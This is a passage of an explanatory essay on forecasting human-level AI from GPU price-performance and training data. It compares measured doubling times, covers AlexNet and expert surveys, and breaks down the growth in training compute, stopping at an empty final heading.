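# Forecasting human-level AI from GPU price-performance and training data

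## The argument from cheaper GPUs and more data to a date

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a typical human. Some forecasters ask experts, and others extend trends. One group of forecasts extends two trends, in the price of computing and the supply of training data. By an often repeated figure, the amount of computing a dollar buys on graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel) doubles every 15 months. The web has also supplied enormous quantities of text and images for AI systems to learn from. Together, these trends suggest a simple method of estimating how much computing and data human-level AI needs, then finding the year in which someone can afford both.

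### How a neural network learns

These systems are neural networks, which are long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training then adjusts them to improve the output.

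A language model learns by predicting text. The training program feeds it a passage from a web page and holds back the next word. The model assigns a probability to every word that might follow, and the program compares these probabilities with the word that did follow. If the right word got only 2%, the program shifts each of the model's weights very slightly in the direction that would have raised that figure, then repeats the process with another passage. Backpropagation is the procedure that works out these shifts, from the last layer back to the first. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could train networks of several layers. Nobody writes rules of grammar into such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example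 of an image network that learns through corrected mistakes to detect edges in its first layers and combine them into faces or objects in deeper ones.

Training needs examples because a network learns nearly everything it can do from them. A large network trained on few examples tends to overfit, meaning that it fits those examples closely but does badly on new ones. Training also needs arithmetic, because each example requires a calculation through the weights, forwards to make a prediction and backwards to correct it. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights times the number of examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples it.

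Most of that arithmetic is the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the result can be computed independently, so a chip that does thousands of small sums at once finishes far sooner than one that does them one at a time. Engineers had designed GPUs to do this for 3D graphics. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made it much easier to use GPUs for other work, including neural networks.

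### Units and growth rates

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is how many FLOP a chip does each second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. FLOP/s relates to training compute as a car's speed relates to the distance it has covered.

An RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, completes about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year of running at full capacity, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the safety report cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One RTX 3090 would need about 90,000 years to do that much computation. Developers finish in weeks or months by using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

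Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on about 4 billion tokens and GPT-4 (2023) on almost 13 trillion.

Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. A chip that does 100 trillion FLOP/s and costs $10,000 offers 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If price-performance grows steadily it has a doubling time, and a doubling time of T months converts into more familiar terms as follows:

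- growth in a year = 2^(12/T)
- months until a tenfold gain = 3.32 × T, because 2^3.32 is about 10

If GPU price-performance doubles every 15 months (T = 15), it grows by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, each year and takes about 4.2 years to grow tenfold. The 15-month figure is disputed, and Our World in Data puts the doubling time at about 2.5 years, which would double the wait for a tenfold gain to 8.3 years.

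### AlexNet, where the two trends met

The standard example of what cheap computing and plentiful data can do together dates from 2012, when neural networks were an old idea with a poor reputation. Researchers had largely given up on them by the early 1970s, and even after a revival in the 1980s, the networks could not consistently beat other methods.

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, who set out in 2006 to build a collection of images covering every noun in English. Her group gathered pictures from the internet and paid gig workers to label them. The collection, ImageNet, has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which research groups competed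 on a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, entered a network with 60 million weights, later named AlexNet. Alex Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists the winning errors:

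| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | a system without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained human makes about 5% errors on the same task, so the machines passed the human score three years after AlexNet.

The years just before 2012 come close to a controlled comparison. During the contest's first two years, researchers had ImageNet but no successful GPU-trained network, and Hsu describes the gains by the end of that time as marginal. In 2011 a Swiss group had a GPU-trained network, DanNet, which won four image contests, but on smaller datasets, and computer vision researchers mostly carried on as before. The field changed only when researchers had both. Ilya Sutskever, Krizhevsky's fellow student, had already believed that neural networks would perform better as more data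 became available. The forecasts discussed here in effect extend that belief to human-level AI.

The same story also shows how much the bet leaves out. Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU software and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. People had to make Li's labels, which did not already exist on the web. It is also hard to see how anyone could have predicted 2012 from chip prices and image counts, because nobody knew how much computing power or how many images the task required. Human-level AI also has no equivalent of the contest's fixed set of test images and human score to beat.

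### The premises

Written out, the forecasting argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Computing gets cheaper at a steady rate. Checking this means following chip prices year by year (the next section) and then working out how much training compute a budget buys (the third).
2. Enough training data exists. The check is to compare the data that a human-level system would need with the stock that people have produced (the fourth section).
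3. A known amount of compute and data suffices for human-level AI. Everything here depends on how the forecaster picks the threshold (the fifth section).
4. Nothing else is scarce. Better methods, skilled people, money and electricity either do not matter or will turn up when needed (the sixth and seventh sections).
5. Therefore human-level AI arrives by year X. The sixth section calculates X, and the eighth looks at how earlier forecasters' values of X have fared.

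If all four premises are true, the date can be calculated from today's compute. The time remaining is the number of doublings between the compute that someone can afford today and the compute that suffices for human-level AI, multiplied by the doubling time.

There are decent reasons to forecast from these trends. Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a review of past technology forecasts in which quantitative trends typically did better than expert judgment. It adds that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which kind of machine will do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, counts compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value because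 they follow from the economics of hardware.

Even so, Muehlhauser put very little weight on the hardware version of the argument, and he objected to the third and fourth premises. In the form he examined, forecasters used the human brain as their threshold. They estimated how much computation a brain does, then found the year in which that much would become affordable. But the estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At a 15-month doubling time, each order of magnitude shifts the date by 4.2 years, so a disagreement of four orders of magnitude shifts it by almost 17 years, even if chip prices are measured accurately.

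Against the fourth premise he pointed out that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware and the reverse, and that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. That was in 2015, and the decade since has been kinder to hardware than they expected. Our World in Data attributes recent progress more to building larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. The premise as worded is still too strong. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and asked some of them to imagine the past decade with half as much of one input: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on datasets, funding or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, but not by a wide margin, and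 they expected a substantial loss from every one of the five. (So many answered exactly 0% or 100% that the researchers suspect some had misread the question.)

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that funding, talent and algorithms have all grown alongside computing, so a trend in what AI can do already includes their contribution. This reply works, but it replaces the fourth premise with the premise that these other inputs will keep growing as they have. That is a forecast about budgets and research as well as chips, and GPU prices are poor evidence for it.

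### What counts as human-level

Forecasters also use the term "human-level AI" in the conclusion in several ways. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI, often a near-synonym for human-level AI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Grace and colleagues set a much higher bar for high-level machine intelligence, which they say is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". AI may meet the first definition many years before it meets the second.

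The same survey shows how much wording alone can change a forecast date. Its second question was about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

That 69-year gap is very odd. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or predicted when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be capable. The questions about labour also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through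 concrete cases may have made people more cautious. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the newest round of the survey, which the organisers conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The two dates were earlier, 2042 and 2098, but still 56 years apart.

Comparisons between different groups of forecasters are harder to interpret, because both the people and the definition differ. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which AGI meant a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of those polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The poll is too small to represent the field well, but it shows that some researchers put the date in the past if the definition is loose enough. A single forecaster can also give different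 dates for different definitions. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg, of Google DeepMind, puts "full" AGI three to six years after "minimal" AGI.

Sarma and colleagues note that even when people share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data, they often reach very different conclusions. Still, a forecast based on hardware prices is especially sensitive to any cost limit in the definition. Muehlhauser defined human-level AI unusually precisely, as a machine that, for 95% of the occupations in the US government's list, performs at least as well as the median worker, after no more than six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. He suggested that someone interested in the job market might instead ask for 70% of occupations, twelve months of training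 and a cost no higher than a human's.

Suppose a machine costs 10,000 times as much to run as a human worker, the most the limit allows, and only cheaper chips bring that cost down. Matching the cost of a human worker then takes 13.3 doublings of price-performance, which is 16.6 years at 15 months each or 33 years at two and a half years each. The machine can do the same work throughout that period, so a forecast of "human-level" AI that doesn't name a price is ambiguous by at least 16 years.

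## Measuring how fast GPU computing gets cheaper

The steady fall in the price of computing looks like the easiest of the argument's premises to check, because manufacturers publish the speeds of their chips and most chips have a recorded price. The usual claim is that GPU price-performance doubles every 15 months, which would mean that a dollar buys 256 times as much computing after ten years. Nearly all researchers who have measured it have found slower growth. The better recent measurements give doubling times between about 1.7 and 2.5 years, and some older ones give four or five years.

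The method is simple enough. A researcher lists GPUs with their release dates, divides the speed of each by its price and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the results:

log₂(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + t/T

Here t is the date in years, a is the starting level and T is the doubling time. If a dollar bought 10 billion FLOP/s in 2015 and 40 billion in 2020, the logarithm rose by 2 in five years, so T is 2.5 years. Estimates of T differ because researchers make different choices about which chips to include, what kind of arithmetic to count, whose price to use and how far back to go. Some of these choices change T by years.

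### Which chips to include

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, merged two older collections into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Across the whole list, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, and 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month.

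The best-value chips improved more slowly than the typical one, perhaps because typical chips were catching up. A lab that replaces mediocre chips with good ones gets more computing per dollar even in a year when no chip improves, but it can make that switch only once. Epoch AI suspected that such switches explained part of the 2.07-year figure for machine-learning GPUs, since the older ones on its list were of middling value and the newest were near the top. It settled on about 2.5 years and considered anything under two years or over three implausible.

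Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, instead followed a single product line, the 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. They object that broad lists give a lot of weight to chips that hardly anyone uses. On 32-bit arithmetic, their chips gained 51% in speed a year, against 28% in Epoch AI's later studies of a wider range of hardware. They describe the two sets of results as substantially different, which is true for speed but not for speed per dollar, where the yearly gains are 31% and 30%. Nvidia's data-centre chips improve in speed much more quickly than the broader range, but they also get more expensive, which cancels nearly all of the extra gain. The choice of chips therefore matters a lot for forecasting how fast the best chip will be, but rather little for forecasting what a dollar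 will buy, at least at this precision.

### Which kind of arithmetic to count

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 32 in the FP32 format and 16 in FP16. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, but the circuits are smaller and the chip has less data to move, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks work well enough with coarsely rounded numbers, and chipmakers have redesigned their products to use them. Nvidia added FP16 circuits to its data-centre GPUs in 2016, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which specialise in multiplying small matrices. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the two changes raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold.

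The choice of number format can change the measured rate more than any other choice. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives rates for three kinds of arithmetic. The price of FP32 computing fell tenfold in about 17 years, a doubling time (T) of 5.1 years. The same fall took about 10 years for FP16 (T = 3.0) and about 5 years for FP16 fused multiply-adds (T = 1.5). A fused multiply-add, the operation Tensor Cores perform, multiplies and adds in one step.

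The fused multiply-add series comes nearer to 15 months than any other measurement of GPU prices. Before rounding, AI Impacts found a tenfold fall in about 4 years at launch prices and about 4.5 years at market prices, which are doubling times of 14 and 16 months. But the data covered only about five years, from late 2014 to the start of 2020, and Epoch AI thought the trend's nine data points were too few. AI Impacts itself suspected that the fast fall in price reflected half-precision computing catching up as designers gave it more of the chip, rather than more fundamental progress. Epoch AI found an FP16 doubling time of 2.3 years in 91 GPUs, with a wide interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years.

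There is a decent case for the 15-month figure based on lower-precision arithmetic, but only over a single decade. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding by Hobbhahn and others that machine-learning GPUs doubled in price-performance about every two years, and that specialised hardware, such as circuits for lower-precision formats, added up to another factor of ten. If developers gained that factor of ten over one decade, price-performance would double about every 14 months. They could not repeat the gain in the next decade, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit.

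### Peak speed, real speed and memory

Nearly all these measurements use the peak speed from a chip's specification sheet, which is the number of calculating units times the operations each does per clock tick times the ticks per second. Real programs run slower. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's peak figures assume a clock speed that the chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot.

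This would not matter for T if programs always reached the same share of the peak, because a constant factor changes the height of the line and leaves its slope alone. There is some evidence that they did in the years before Tensor Cores. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) compares peak FP32 speeds with scores from Passmark, a website that collects results from a standard test program. By peak speed, computing per dollar rose tenfold in 10 to 16 years, so T was between 3.0 and 4.8 years. By test scores T was 3.7 years, comfortably inside that range. (The page is unusually frank about the quality of its data. The researchers kept getting unbelievable results and then hunting for the error, and they warn that the errors still left are probably those that make the results look believable.)

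Memory is improving more slowly than processor speed, which is a reason to expect the gap between peak and real speed to widen. A GPU keeps most of its data in memory chips beside the processor, which has to wait for that data to arrive. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between them each second. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years and memory capacity every 3.3 years, while FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years. FP16 speed per dollar rose 41% a year, doubling about every two years, while bandwidth per dollar rose only 8% a year, doubling about every nine.

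How much this matters depends on the program. When a chip multiplies two large matrices, it uses each number many times after fetching it, so it can come fairly close to its peak speed. If a program uses each number only once or twice, the processor mostly waits for data, and the cost of running the program falls at closer to the rate at which bandwidth gets cheaper. FLOP/s per dollar therefore probably overstates how quickly useful computing gets cheaper, and a chip's specifications aren't enough to work out by how much.

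### Whose price, and in which dollars

The price of a GPU is harder to determine than its speed. Large customers negotiate their own prices for data-centre chips, and Nvidia typically announces no retail price for the most powerful ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they could not find reliable prices for them.

For ordinary cards, researchers can compare the launch price with what shops later charged. AI Impacts did this for FP32 over nearly the same years. Price-performance improved tenfold in about 13.5 years using launch prices and about 17 years using shop prices, so T rises from 4.1 to 5.1 years. Launch prices miss later discounts, while shop prices move with demand, as in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners bought up GPUs and pushed prices higher. AI Impacts preferred shop prices because it considered them closer to what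 people paid, but noted that they may differ from what a company pays for GPUs in bulk.

Some estimates also count the cost of the hardware around the chip. One comparison by Epoch AI takes the price of a complete Nvidia server with eight GPUs, including its internal connections, and divides it by eight. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looks at whole installations with many thousands of chips. Each year, the 16-bit speed of the leading installations grew by a factor of 2.5 and their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 each year, which is a doubling time of 2.5 years. That is slower than the two-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic on single chips, though the two studies cover different periods.

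Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. It shortens T a little, because a chip whose price stays the same while other prices rise has become cheaper in real terms. The newest Epoch AI series grows by 45% a year in ordinary dollars and 49% after adjusting for consumer prices, which lowers T from 1.9 to 1.7 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their prices. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5% a year would lower their FP16 figure from about 2.0 to 1.9 years.

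Our World in Data (2025) charts only GPUs that developers have used to train notable AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. It excludes Google's own AI chips, the TPUs (tensor processing units). It measures performance at FP32 and uses launch prices, adjusted for consumer price inflation. Any doubling time calculated from the chart depends on these choices.

### Which years, and which line through them

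The newest measurement is the closest to what a forecaster needs. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated companies' quarterly purchases of 24 types of AI chip from 2023 to 2025. It divided the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter by the total spending on them, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. To stop narrower number formats from inflating the result, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones therefore gets the same score in both formats.

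By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, with a doubling time of 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Until mid-2024 it grew only 6% a year, which would double it in about 12 years. Then buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips, and price-performance roughly doubled each year for the next year and a half. New generations come out every couple of years, so a growth rate measured over just one or two of them depends mostly on the start and end dates.

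AI Impacts had found a similar plateau when it looked at launch prices in early 2020. No GPU had beaten the best FP32 performance per dollar of 2017. The researchers offered $20 on a popular Facebook group to anyone who could find one that had, and nobody claimed the money. They declined to call it a slowdown because the years 2009 to 2011 had looked equally flat.

The Epoch AI series has other limitations. It uses peak speed, and it gives most chips one estimated price for their whole time on sale. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper relative to Nvidia's, whose price includes a large profit. In the second quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 18 times the performance per dollar of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. An average over such different chips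 can change just because the mix changes. Still, comparing two individual chips gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers first received in quantity in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times better per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

The method used to fit a line to the same data can change T. In 2018 a group posted a curve for GPU price-performance on an online forum, and a commenter objected that the group should not have given every point equal weight. Errors tend to grow with the values, so in a fit to the raw numbers a small percentage error in a recent point counts for more than a huge one in an old point. The commenter suggested taking logarithms first. The group answered that it had done so, but had then weighted each point by the square root of its value because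 the points did not lie on a straight line even on a logarithmic scale. The commenter preferred the unweighted fit, and the group offered to bet on whether that fit was really better.

Suppose price-performance doubles every year for five years and then every three years for another five, with one data point a year. An unweighted line fitted to the logarithms gives a doubling time of 1.5 years. Weighting the squared error at each point by the square root of its value gives later points more influence and raises the estimate to 1.8 years. Both estimates are well below three years, the doubling time at the end of the period and the one a forecaster needs. Another participant in the 2018 discussion suggested joining two separate lines, which seems to me to describe such data better, but the date of the break needs a good reason. There was one in that case, because GPUs improved unusually fast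 from 2007 to 2012, while manufacturers were turning graphics hardware into general-purpose computers.

### The measurements side by side

| Measurement | What it covers | Doubling time (years) | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15-month claim | GPUs, no clear source | 1.25 | 256 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 1.7 | 54 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP16 | 2.0 | 31 times |
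| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 machine-learning GPUs, FP32 | 2.07 | 28 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.46 | 17 times |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP32 | 2.5 | 15 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | best-value GPU of each month, FP32 | 2.95 | 10 times |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs at launch prices, FP32 | 3.0–4.8 | 4 to 10 times |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs at shop prices, FP32 | 5.1 | 4 times |

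The slowest figures are the least relevant to AI today because they describe FP32 performance on ordinary cards in years when designers were giving more of each chip to FP16. A doubling time of 1.7 to 2.5 years is more sensible for a forecast about AI training. A forecaster who wants one number could use two years, which gives 32 times as much computing per dollar after a decade. The claimed doubling time of 15 months gives eight times as much as that. It is also shorter than 1.4 years, the fast end of the 90% interval for the most favourable recent measurement.

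### Where the 15 months may come from

The first published statement of the 15-month figure for GPUs is hard to find, but for computing in general the figure is old and well supported. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) collects several long histories, including one by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that computing per dollar grew by about 80% a year between 1980 and 2001, doubling every 14 months. AI Impacts' own summary is that it grew tenfold every four years over the 25 years before the report, which is a doubling every 14.4 months.

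AI Impacts remarked in 2017 that forecasters often used this trend to estimate when the hardware for an AI mind would become cheap. The same article found that GPUs were improving much more slowly. Someone may have applied the older number to the newer chips. The older trend was also uneven. Nordhaus found that growth had averaged 55% a year since 1940, a doubling time of 19 months, but was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s.

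Combining chip speeds with launch prices gives the same number. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the FP16 speed of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU doubled every 1.32 years, or 16 months. For all their GPUs, the doubling time is 17 months, or 15 if they count sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Speed per dollar grew more slowly because launch prices rose by about 15% a year. Dividing 1.62, for 62% annual growth in speed, by 1.15 gives 1.41, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, which is a doubling every two years.

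Two well-known "laws" add to the confusion because neither is about price-performance. Moore's law holds that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is about the speed of GPUs. Its original form was a 25-fold gain in five years, or a doubling every 13 months. Epoch AI found that rate far too fast for the period from 2006 to 2021 as a whole.

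Nvidia's 2024 version of the law is bolder, claiming a thousandfold gain in eight years. It compares 19 trillion operations a second on the 2016 P100 with 20,000 trillion on the 2024 B200. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about four and sparsity for another two, so the remaining gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 14 months. That is still very fast, but the comparison uses two selected chips and ignores what they cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject the law as a guide to the future because number formats cannot keep getting shorter.

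### Could growth speed up?

Some people think price-performance doubles even faster than every 15 months. Kurzweil (2006), an inventor and futurist, said that it was doubling every year and that the growth was "double exponential", meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter. His evidence is a plot of the best price-performance in each period since 1900, which curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale.

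*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum essay, extends the plot and defends its use in forecasts. The essay argues that each kind of hardware improves slowly at first, accelerates and then levels off, until another kind takes over. On this view, researchers who study only a few years of GPUs see one technology in its late stage and miss the next. The essay adds one point to the plot, a $270 AMD graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion FLOP/s, and it falls on the old curve. The curve gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and a roughly thousandfold gain between then and 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

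The curve was fitted by eye and is weak support for such a steep forecast, although a century of data is a serious argument and the general point about new technologies has been right several times. A former chip designer replied that, in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing, successive hundredfold gains took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and eleven years up to the same AMD card. Those are doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, so on this evidence growth had slowed. Other commenters raised physical limits: transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

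The author answered that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster. Nvidia has room to cut them. One commenter found that it made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024. If competition eliminated that profit, prices would fall by a little over half. That would slightly more than double price-performance, but it could happen only once. AMD, which made the card on the curve, had much less room to cut prices, having earned only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

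At the predicted doubling time of 0.93 years or less, price-performance should have grown almost eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025, whereas in the newer Epoch AI series it grew 2.5-fold. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kurzweil's plot tracks the best machine and the Epoch AI series tracks the average purchase. But even the TPU v6e, the best-value chip that Epoch AI singles out, offers only about 6.4 times the average performance per dollar of early 2023, based on what Google pays for the chip.

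Pessimists have had a mixed record as well. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues that hardware progress would slow, and points out that transistor density rose by only 50% in the roughly three years between Nvidia's A100 and H100, while the price per transistor went up. Under Moore's law, density would have doubled at least once and the price per transistor would have halved. Much of the recent gain in GPUs has come from specialised circuits and lower-precision numbers, and the gains from both will run out at some point. Yet the Blackwell chips that followed brought a large gain in performance per dollar on a measure that excludes the benefit of lower precision.

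## Working out how much training compute the money buys

To turn price-performance into training compute, a forecaster also needs the amount spent on hardware, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' peak speed that the training program achieves:

training compute = hardware spending × price-performance × training time × share of peak speed

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) gives figures for the clusters of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips used to train xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Such a cluster cost $4–5 billion in total and had a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If it runs for three and a half months (9.2 million seconds) at 40% of that peak, it completes about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's estimate is a little lower, at 3 × 10²⁶. The formula uses the purchase price of the whole cluster, but the run itself costs much less because the owner can keep using the chips afterwards.

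Anyone who knows a model's design can check such an estimate by counting the operations used in training. OpenAI used both methods for AlexNet. Two graphics cards with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each, running for five and a half days at an assumed 33% of peak, complete 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations needed to process 1.2 million images 90 times each gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods do not always agree this closely, and OpenAI warns that estimates from hardware and training time can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

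### How much of the growth comes from cheaper chips

Because the four factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its own yearly growth divided by the logarithm of the total yearly growth. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates updated in November 2026. If chip price-performance doubles every 15 months, the fastest commonly used figure, it grows by a factor of 1.74 a year. Its share is then log 1.74 ÷ log 5, or 0.34, which is only about a third of the growth.

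Training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, as Epoch AI found. The share of peak speed has risen by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, though Epoch AI had data on only 22 models for that. Whatever remains must come from spending on hardware:

| Price-performance | Its share of the growth | Longer training | Better use of peak speed | Spending | Implied growth in spending |
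|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 15 months | 34% | 21% | 6% | 39% | 1.9 times a year |
| Grows 49% a year | 25% | 21% | 6% | 48% | 2.2 times a year |
| Doubles every 2.46 years | 18% | 21% | 6% | 56% | 2.4 times a year |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Spending is the largest factor in every row. Its share is larger still if it includes the cost of longer training, since a run that occupies a cluster for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5 times a year probably does include this, because 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. Counted this way, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the other quarter.

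Epoch AI has also split the growth by counting chips instead of dollars. Each year developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, used 1.69 times as many of them and trained for 1.53 times as long. The number of chips was the largest factor, accounting for about 40% of the growth. This version understates the role of money because newer chips cost more. If chip prices rise by 15% a year, as Nvidia's launch prices did, 1.69 times as many chips cost 1.94 times as much, close to the 1.9-fold yearly growth in the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers.

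### The trend OpenAI found in 2018

Training compute seems to have grown much faster in the past. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew 300,000-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have produced only a 12-fold increase, according to the original text, as quoted by AI Impacts. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

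That explanation implied a limit. The largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, spending has to grow about eightfold, and $5 million growing at that rate passes $1 trillion in about six years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had raised the problem of affordability by July 2018. OpenAI agreed that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought it was a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

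OpenAI's trend stopped almost at once. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2022 that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero used, whereas it would have been more than a hundred times as much if the trend had continued. CSET blamed the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips, among other things, and expected growth to slow further.

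AlphaGo Zero was also a poor choice of end point. Its developers spent most of its compute on simulating games to produce training data, and Epoch AI found that it and one other Go program "single-handedly warp the trend". When Epoch AI left both out, it still found that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year. It suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it, but that beyond roughly 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters.

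People often took OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner than expected. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that the same data support the opposite conclusion. If compute grew faster than anyone realised, then the progress of those years also required more compute, and each additional unit produced less progress than people had thought. The growth was also harder to sustain than people had assumed. This is a fair objection to any forecast that assumes faster compute growth without also raising its estimate of the compute that human-level AI needs.

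### The largest training runs now

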